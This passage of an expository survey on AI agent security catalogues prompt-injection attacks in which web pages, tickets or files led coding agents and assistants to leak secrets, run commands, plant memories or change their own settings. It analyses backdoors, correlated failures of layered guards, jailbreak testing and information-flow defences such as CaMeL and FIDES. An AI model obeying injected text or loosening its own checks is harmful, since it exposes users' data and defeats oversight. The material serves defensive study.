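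The paper sorts the attacks by the security principles they violated. *Least privilege* means giving each part only the permissions it needs. *Tamper resistance* means an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base. *Secure information flow* means private data can't end up in untrusted places, even through several permitted steps. Under the *human weak link* principle, designers should allow for people who misunderstand a prompt or choose a bad setting. The last principle is *complete mediation*. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, and the table lists the other principles they violated.

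| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made the coding agent publish its files through a testing tool | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Hidden instructions made it send passwords and keys to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor AgentFlayer | A ticket in a task tracker made the code editor leak login details | Least privilege |
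| Claude Code | Text in a code file made the agent send out secrets through `ping`, which needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made the assistant find private data and hide it in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| AI ClickFix | A web page got an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |
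| ChatGPT memory | A web page planted a lasting instruction to leak conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The coding agent changed its own settings to allow the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file made the chatbot run code that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
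| ChatGPT Operator | A web page got the agent to copy personal data from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |

The sorting involves some judgement. For the memory attack, the paper's text also lists least privilege, because the app could contact any server at any time. For the Cursor attack, it adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. That attack worked only if the developer had turned off some of the editor's approval prompts.

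The examples show that well-known products had these weaknesses, but not how common each weakness is. Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, found ten of the eleven. Nearly all the attacks use prompt injection to extract data or run commands, so information flow unsurprisingly comes up every time. The claim that the principles could have prevented the attacks is also made with hindsight, and the paper accepts that some of the remedies don't exist yet. For ChatGPT Operator, it rejects user confirmation of every page visit as too burdensome and calls information-flow control for language models an open problem.

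### Whether the model belongs in the trusted base

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a March survey of agents' attack surface, instead counts the model's weights and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as part of the trusted computing base. It also includes the sandbox, the stored credentials and the index of the organisation's own documents. Yet the survey calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and assumes that it may follow any malicious instruction it receives.

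Part of the disagreement is about what "the model" means. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the weights because an attacker who altered them could control the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* focuses on the model's output, which can be hostile even when nobody has altered the weights.

A developer who includes the weights among the trusted components has to protect them by checking that the file is the right one, vetting suppliers and restricting who can edit the system prompt. Any security claim then depends on the weights having no *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. But the developer can then rely on the model's judgement where no simple rule exists, for example to decide whether a reply reveals something confidential.

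If the developer leaves the model out of the base, the claim doesn't depend on the weights and still holds if the developer switches to another supplier's model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis without new attack experiments, argues that controls outside the model can reject the actions that an unknown backdoor triggers. But the developer has to write a rule for everything that matters, and strict rules will sometimes block legitimate work.

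*Agent-Sentry* (2026) assumes that the underlying model, the system prompt and the user are trustworthy, but that text from a tool may take control of the model while it is running. Its threat model therefore covers prompt injection but not a backdoor in the weights.

Whether a component belongs in the trusted base depends on the guarantee. The email assistant can guarantee that nothing goes to an address outside the address book without approval, whatever either model does, so both models are outside the base for that guarantee. A guarantee that the summaries are accurate would depend on the reading model, so that model would be inside the base. Keeping private mail from the attacker depends on the user as well as the gateway, although developers rarely list the user as part of the trusted base.

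### Attack–defence trees

The formula for the email assistant can also be drawn as an *attack tree*, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. An *attack–defence tree* adds the defences that make particular steps harder. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for the design of a healthcare assistant that uses health records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. They considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them.

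They scored how easy each step is with the exploitability formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating software flaws:

$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI.$$

The four factors cover how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to do something. A higher score means an easier step. The tree uses the highest score when the attacker can choose between steps, and the lowest when the attacker has to complete all of them, in any order or a fixed one, because the hardest step limits the attack.

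To interfere with medical procedures by prompt injection, an attacker first needs a way to influence the model's input. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways, such as stealing a clinician's login or infecting a user's computer, with scores from 2.07 to 3.89. The easiest way and the injection itself both score 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the harm and rounding up gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The table shows how defences change the scores. The cost levels run from 1, for a minor change to settings, to 4, for a programme across the whole organisation.

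| Defences | Gaining influence | Injecting the prompt | Whole path | Severity | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and mark off the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

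Protecting only users' computers achieves less than protecting all five ways in, because the attacker can switch to another. Human approval adds to the cost without lowering the score, because gaining influence is already just as hard. A developer can therefore use a tree to see where more spending would be wasted, at least by this measure.

The numbers are much less reliable than the structure. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the scores from published software flaws that seemed comparable, and most of the undefended paths came out at exactly 7.5. They treat the results as a ranking of options. They also assumed the benefit of cleaning and marking off the input, and the adaptive tests of Spotlighting give reason to doubt it.

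### How much compromise to assume

Every system fails if the attacker controls all of it, so an analyst can always reach an alarming conclusion by assuming enough. An unlimited assumption says nothing useful about which design is better. The remedy is to ask what each set of components would cost the attacker to control. Let $c(s)$ be the cost of controlling the set $s$, and $W_s$ the worst harm an attacker could do with it. For an attacker with budget $B$, the counterpart of $W_B$ is

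$$W^{(B)} = \max_{s\,:\,c(s)\le B} W_s.$$

Suppose for illustration that finding a message that takes over the email assistant's planning model costs \$10, which is plausible given Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0. Getting a user to approve a bad message costs \$50, and finding a flaw in the gateway costs \$100,000. Against one user, the attacker would take over the planning model and get the user's approval, for \$60. Against 10,000 users, the same message works on every planning model, but getting every user's approval costs \$500,000. Attacking the gateway is then cheaper, because one flaw exposes all the users. A developer with many customers therefore has to defend against attackers that a single user could reasonably ignore.

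Compromising a set of components together can take much less effort than compromising them all separately. One email may take over both the reading model and the planning model, and the same wording may also get past the guard. The scores in the healthcare study, by contrast, can understate the effort because they count only the hardest step. An attack with two equally hard steps scores the same as an attack with one, even though the attacker has to carry out both.

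Tracing also finds routes that may not work in practice. *AgentXploit* (2026) defines an attack path as a feasible chain from something the attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as changing a file or running a command. It uses a system's source code to find candidate paths, but testers still have to run the attack to show that a candidate is exploitable. If the attack fails, the analyst can raise the path's estimated difficulty, but only a check that the attacker can't bypass justifies removing the path.

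For some decisions, expected loss is a better guide than the worst case:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,L(s),$$

where $\Pr(s)$ is the probability that the attacker gains control of exactly the set $s$ during a year, and $L(s)$ is the resulting loss. This works well when losses are limited, recoverable and frequent enough to estimate, as with card fraud at a large bank. It also gives credit for alerts, logs and quick recovery. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave these out of their exploitability scores because they don't make an attack harder, although they do reduce the damage.

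The developer could hold every outgoing message for the user's approval, including messages to contacts. This would close the route through the helpful colleague. A user who sends 20 messages a day and takes ten seconds to approve each would lose about 20 hours a year. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and it would cost the user \$5,000, the approvals save at most \$5 a year on average. Most people should refuse that trade. A journalist whose mailbox names confidential sources might accept it, because attackers choose their targets, so the guess of 1 in 1,000 may be too low for the journalist, and a leak would permanently expose the sources.

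## Why several learned defences may fail together

Developers often put a guard in front of a language model so that an attack has to get past both. Suppose the email assistant's guard misses 2% of malicious messages and, with the guard switched off, the planning model complies with 5% of them. A common estimate of how often both defences fail is the product of the two rates, which here is 0.1% of malicious messages, or 1 in 1,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this product rule as the arithmetic behind layered defences, on the condition that the layers fail independently. Learned components often don't fail independently.

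### The calculation without independence

Let $A$ be the event that the guard misses a message, and $B$ the event that the model complies with the same message. The probability of both is always

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\cdot P(B \mid A).$$

$P(B \mid A)$ is the model's compliance rate on messages the guard misses. The product rule holds only if this rate is 5%, the same as for all malicious messages. But the model may be more likely than average to comply with a message that the guard misses. If it complies with half of them, both defences fail on 1% of messages, ten times the product rule's figure.

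If nobody knows how the failures overlap, the two separate rates only set limits:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ P(A)+P(B)-1\bigr)\ \le\ P(A \cap B)\ \le\ \min\bigl(P(A),\,P(B)\bigr).$$

Here the joint rate can range from 0, if the model refuses every message the guard misses, to 2%, if it complies with all of them. In the second case, the model's own resistance adds no protection beyond the guard's.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the overlap as a correlation $\rho$ between the two failures. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the separate failure rates,

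$$P(A \cap B) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

If the guard's and the model's failures have a correlation of 0.1, their joint failure rate is 0.4%, and at a correlation of 0.3 it is 1.0%. Even a weak correlation can make the product rule underestimate the joint rate by a factor of four. The second defence may still be worth having, since a joint rate of 1% is half the guard's own failure rate.

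### One message that defeats both

These rates describe messages drawn at random from a test set. An attacker who searches for messages needs only one that defeats both defences. Let $F_G$ be the set of messages the guard misses and $F_M$ the set the model complies with. If there are no other defences, the worst-case harm $W$ is 1 when the two sets share a message and 0 otherwise.

Even if two defences fail independently, a message that defeats both must exist as long as each has a failure rate above zero, because the joint rate is then also above zero. The joint rate affects how long the attacker has to search. Blind guessing takes 1,000 tries on average at a joint rate of 0.1%, and 100 tries at 1%. An adaptive search can be much faster because it can target both defences at once, as Zhan and colleagues did with their combined loss. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite research in which attackers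 defeated pipelines of models and guards layer by layer.

### Why learned layers share failures

Two defences can fail together simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others, even if neither defence influences the other. Suppose 90% of malicious messages are crude, and both the guard and the model stop all of them. The other 10% are well disguised. The guard misses 20% of these and the model complies with 50%, independently of each other. Overall, the guard still misses 2% and the model still complies with 5%, as before, but both fail on 10% × 20% × 50% = 1% of messages.

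In general, let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that the two defences fail on message $x$. If their random variation on any one message is independent, then

$$P(A \cap B) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive when the same messages tend to be difficult for both, and the product rule then understates the joint rate.

Learned defences may have difficulty with the same messages for several reasons. Developers may train them on the same public text and the same collections of old attacks, so a disguise missing from one training set is probably missing from the others. The defences may also share a base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further for a particular job. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's guards for its Claude models include fine-tuned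 versions of Claude.

Attacks also often transfer from one network to another, as the Go adversaries did. A guard that screens incoming email has to read the same hostile text as the model.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had already tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the system runs all the versions, and a voter selects the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

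In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

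Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

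The statistical test measures how far the observed number $K$ is from the number expected in $n$ tests:

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}},$$

where $P_{\text{more}}$ is the probability, under independence, that more than one program fails on an input. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and $z$ was 100.51.

One pair of programs failed together as often as their failure counts allowed. Out of a million inputs, a program from Virginia failed on 323 and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed on. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

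Different programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and didn't show N-version programming to be useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

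In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. They also list shared training data and related models as factors that could affect the result.

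Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. But these averages are for random inputs, not inputs an attacker has chosen.

### Combining weak defences against altered images

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one against slightly altered images. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew every detail of each, and the attacks defeated all three. The researchers who designed two of the combinations had chosen the parts to make up for each other's weaknesses. The third combined three separately published detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

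Warren He and colleagues measured the strength of a combination of detectors by how much the attacker had to change an image. Without a defence, the average change was 0.11 in Euclidean distance. With all three detectors running, the attack still succeeded with an average change of 0.18, which was 60% larger but still too small for a person to notice.

They also tested how well an attack built for one detector worked on the others. Success rates ranged from 18% to 96% and depended on which detector in a pair the attack was built for. Images built to fool the detector by Gong and colleagues fooled the one by Feinman and colleagues 96% of the time, but images built for Feinman's detector fooled Gong's only 21% of the time. Two detectors can therefore look much more independent when tested in one direction than in the other.

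### Anthropic's classifier safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, makes the best-documented case for layering learned defences. It describes classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated the classifiers' training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues argue that the classifiers and the model complement each other because their weaknesses rarely coincide, like the holes in stacked slices of Swiss cheese.

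The main concern was the *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one in an early version of the defence and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed only because a programming error let users see some text after a classifier had flagged it.

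The early version refused too many ordinary requests for general use, so Anthropic built another. The new version refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These two figures give a rough estimate of $P(A \mid B)$, the classifiers' miss rate on attacks that succeed against the model alone. The model alone failed on 86% of the attempts and the whole system on fewer than 5%, so the classifiers missed fewer than about 6% of the attempts that the model would have answered. The new version increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the early version, so they don't show how well the new one resists a determined attacker.

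Cunningham and colleagues found new weaknesses in this design and tested three replacements. The *exchange classifier* evaluates each answer together with the question. In the *two-stage cascade*, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. In the table, an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column shows the extra compute each design needs, with the old design set at 100.

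| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of real requests | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found no universal jailbreak. The large fall in cost is well supported, but the evidence that this version is more secure than the two-stage cascade is weaker. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, testers would find one or none almost half the time. The test conditions also changed between systems.

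The results for the cascade depended heavily on who was searching for attacks. Participants in the paid testing programme found no universal jailbreak for it either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A cascade also differs from the layers in the product rule. The second classifier only sees what the first one flags, so anything the first misses gets through. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of attacks, and the second clears a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the whole system misses

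$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

The two-stage system's miss rate can't be lower than $m_1$, the miss rate of its first stage. Setting the first stage to flag freely keeps $m_1$ low, and the second stage prevents refusals for most wrongly flagged users. In the production version, the first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the second stage.

Combining different kinds of classifier improved detection. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a small external classifier stopped more attacks than a pair of external classifiers that used more compute. This is evidence that learned defences can make partly different errors, but the exchanges were a fixed set that nobody had designed to defeat the probe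 and classifier together.

### Joint failures measured in 2026

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among five checks on the actions that agents propose, such as deleting a database. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was ordinary code with 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The test set had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

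| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate under independence | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges are worth 1.3 independent layers by this measure, and the rules with one judge are worth 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

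A check's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to a combination. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the larger rule set caught nothing that the original rules and a group of three judges had both missed.

The result favours mixing learned checks with ordinary code, but it doesn't establish that their failures are independent, and the statistical test Yang planned for that purpose was inconclusive. Nobody was attacking the checks, and Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% on a set of actions from a field they weren't written for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends adding layers outside the model, but those layers limit what the agent can do and don't depend on recognising an attack.

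Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attackers to test seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, attacking each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests. Among the six safeguards other than the guard, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs. Two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard had a similar correlation, 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Accounting for this difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards. The study therefore can't show whether any two safeguards share a weakness beyond failing on the easier requests.

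Against the first attack method, the guard cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, while most of the other safeguards made no clear difference. Against a second method with a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard let through 19%. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates using the 3% figure would therefore have underestimated the second method's success by a factor of about six, even if the safeguards failed independently.

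### What a test of layers has to report

Knowing how often each defence fails on its own isn't enough to tell a good combination from a bad one. The table shows two invented versions of the email assistant, each tested with the same 10,000 malicious messages.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard misses, out of all messages | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Model complies, out of all messages | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
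| Model complies, out of those the guard missed | 10 of 200 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Guard misses, out of those the model complies with | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Both fail | 10 (0.1%) | 100 (1%) |

A report should therefore give the failure rate of the whole system, of each layer alone, and of each layer on the inputs that got past all the other layers. A developer can use the last of these to decide what to improve. In the second version, training the model on more attacks that the guard already catches would lower the model's failure rate when tested alone without making the assistant any safer.

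Testers also have to report which attacks they used for each figure. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that are easy to confuse. Attacking each layer separately shows whether the same harmful requests can get past all of them, perhaps with different wording for each layer. Running the same inputs through every layer gives the joint rate in the formulas above. Only an attack on the assembled system shows what an attacker can achieve against it. In their experiment, combining the results for separate layers underestimated the success rate against the assembled system in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

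Refusals of harmless requests also need to be measured on the whole system, because they add up across layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the separate layers that the whole system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. These requests resembled harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower.

Some checks can pass a decision to a person instead of allowing or blocking an action, and evaluators have to state how they count these cases. One of Yang's judges passed on 47 of the 560 harmful actions in this way. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The lower figure is correct only if someone reviews each of those actions and stops it.

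Measuring how a layer performs on inputs that got past the others takes a lot of data, because a good first layer leaves few inputs to test the second. If the guard misses 2% of malicious messages, a test with 500 of them leaves about 10 for the model. Even if the model refuses all 10, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 26%. Lowering that bound to the 5% that the product rule assumes would take 59 refusals in a row, which requires about 2,950 malicious messages. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

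## Guarantees that hold whatever the language model does

The email assistant's gateway holds a message to an unfamiliar address whether the planning model proposed it for the user or for an attacker. Nobody has to estimate how often the models fail, or whether they fail together, to rely on this rule. But the rule is crude because it lets a compromised planning model send the whole mailbox to any contact, and it leaves the user to judge every message to a stranger. Ordinary code can make finer decisions if it tracks where each instruction and piece of data came from.

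### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, one that plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and another that processes untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, published in 2025, adds an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs the plan and checks each step against a policy.

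Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarize today's emails about a trip to Lisbon and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. One of those emails is from the attacker and contains a hidden instruction to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. A version of the assistant built on CaMeL would handle the request in five steps.

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program:

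```
emails  = search_mail("Lisbon trip", today)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
address = find_contact("Priya")
send_mail(address, summary)
```

2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the emails in a variable, with a tag that records where they came from. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. The interpreter passes the emails to the reading model. The hidden instruction may fool this model, but whatever it writes goes into `summary`, which the interpreter tags as derived from the emails.
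4. The interpreter looks up Priya's address and tags it as coming from the address book.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy. Here the rule is that mail can go out without approval only if the address came from the user's request or the address book. Priya's did, so the interpreter sends the summary.

The agent doesn't forward the invoices, because the program has no line that does so and no email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*, a term from conventional computer security. The agent can only follow a plan that trusted inputs have fixed in advance. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't create new ones.

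A correct plan can still use bad data. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Tom's latest email, an attacker who impersonates Tom can supply the address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program is exactly what the user asked for. However, the address has a tag showing that it came from an email, so the interpreter can hold the message for approval. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL's policies are Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each tool call.

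The assistant's stored notes need the same treatment as its emails. If the planning model read a note planted by an earlier message, the attacker could influence the plan.

### Labels and how they combine

CaMeL's tags are a form of *information-flow control*, in which code attaches labels to data and follows them through a system. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe and test, makes the labels the centre of the design. Each piece of data has an integrity label $I$, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set $R$ of people who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the combined label

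$$(I_1,R_1)\sqcup(I_2,R_2)=(I_1\sqcup I_2,\ R_1\cap R_2),$$

where $I_1\sqcup I_2$ is trusted only if both parts are. If the user, Priya and Tom may read one email, and the user, Tom and the accountant may read another, then only the user and Tom may read a summary of both. If a stranger wrote either email, the summary is untrusted.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. In the strictest version, a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it. Data can go only to people in its set of readers. A looser rule for email might require the decision to send and the choice of recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

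These rules can obstruct the user as well as the attacker. If Priya didn't receive the Lisbon emails, she isn't among their permitted readers, and the assistant can't send her the summary the user asked for. Sending it requires an exception from someone with the authority to grant one. In security engineering, *declassification* is a permitted release of private data, and *endorsement* is a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose.

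Labels also tend to spread to everything. A language model mixes all its input, so outside code can't tell which email influenced which sentence of the output. To be safe, it has to assume that all of them did. If one email in ten comes from a stranger and the model reads 20 emails chosen at random, the chance that its output still counts as trusted is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The set of people permitted to read the output shrinks too, often to the user alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this spread of labels *label explosion*. It suggests measuring how much each input affects the output, for example by removing one and seeing what changes, but treats the problem as unsolved.

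FIDES limits the spread of restrictive labels by keeping the data that carries them out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to a tool or have a quarantined model process the contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time.

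Some tasks require the planner to use information from the data. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, the planner has to determine whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no. An attacker may still control the answer, but one bit can't contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues prove that the label checks can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct transfers of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emails Tom only when a confidential message mentions a merger, Tom learns something from receiving the email, whatever it says. To prevent such inferences, the system would have to block almost every action visible to others once the agent had read anything secret.

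### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The table compares an ordinary agent with FIDES. The last row is the simple average of the four applications.

| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
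| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Label checks halved the ordinary agent's usefulness, because one untrusted item in the conversation was often enough to block the rest of the task. FIDES recovered part of the loss, except in the travel application, where the checks rarely blocked the agent and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many failures in the banking application were intended, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy forbids payments based on an untrusted file.

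Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers examined these by hand and rejected them. Labelling was also unusually easy in this experiment, because they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, and a developer of a real product has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

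CaMeL reduces task success less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrating agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers set no policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning without seeing the data. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, and the researchers had to give it full descriptions of what each tool returns.

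Computer-use agents are a harder case, because they decide where to click by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL's planner write a plan in advance for every situation it could predict. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, measured on 109 OSWorld benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation. The isolated agent had five attempts at each task and completed 28% on the first. For UI-TARS, a small open model, they report a gain from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the isolated version had three attempts and used separate frontier models for planning. On its first attempt, it completed 51 of the 339 automatically scored tasks, while UI-TARS on its own completed 60. Isolation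 therefore still reduces performance even with a better planner, unless the agent can try several times and somehow recognise the successful attempt.

The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

### The conditions behind each guarantee

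*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. A gateway outside the model records the agent's actions and blocks any that would complete a forbidden combination.

All these guarantees depend on a correct policy, complete mediation and a sound trusted computing base, but the specific requirements differ for each guarantee.

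| Guarantee | Policy | Mediation | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL: untrusted text can't add actions to the plan | None needed | Untrusted text has no route to the planning model | Interpreter, planning model, tool descriptions |
| CaMeL: private data goes only to permitted recipients | A correct rule for every tool that can send data | Every tool call goes through the interpreter | Interpreter and the tags on the data |
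| FIDES: only trusted data leads to consequential actions | A correct list of consequential actions | Every tool call passes the label check | Planning loop, labels, language models without backdoors |
| Muruaga's gateway: no forbidden combination of actions in a session | A complete list of forbidden combinations | Every action goes through the gateway | Identity, policy and approval services, signing keys, logs |

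The two CaMeL guarantees depend on the planning model to different degrees. If the model had a backdoor, it could write a harmful program, and the first guarantee would give no protection. Under the second, the interpreter could still block the program from sending private data directly to a forbidden recipient.

The right policy for an agent changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access. Summarizing the issue would require different permissions. Nobody will write rules by hand for each request, and if a language model writes them, the guarantee again depends on a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating requests into formal rules and then verifying the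 translation, but notes that any automatic check that the rules match the request is probabilistic.

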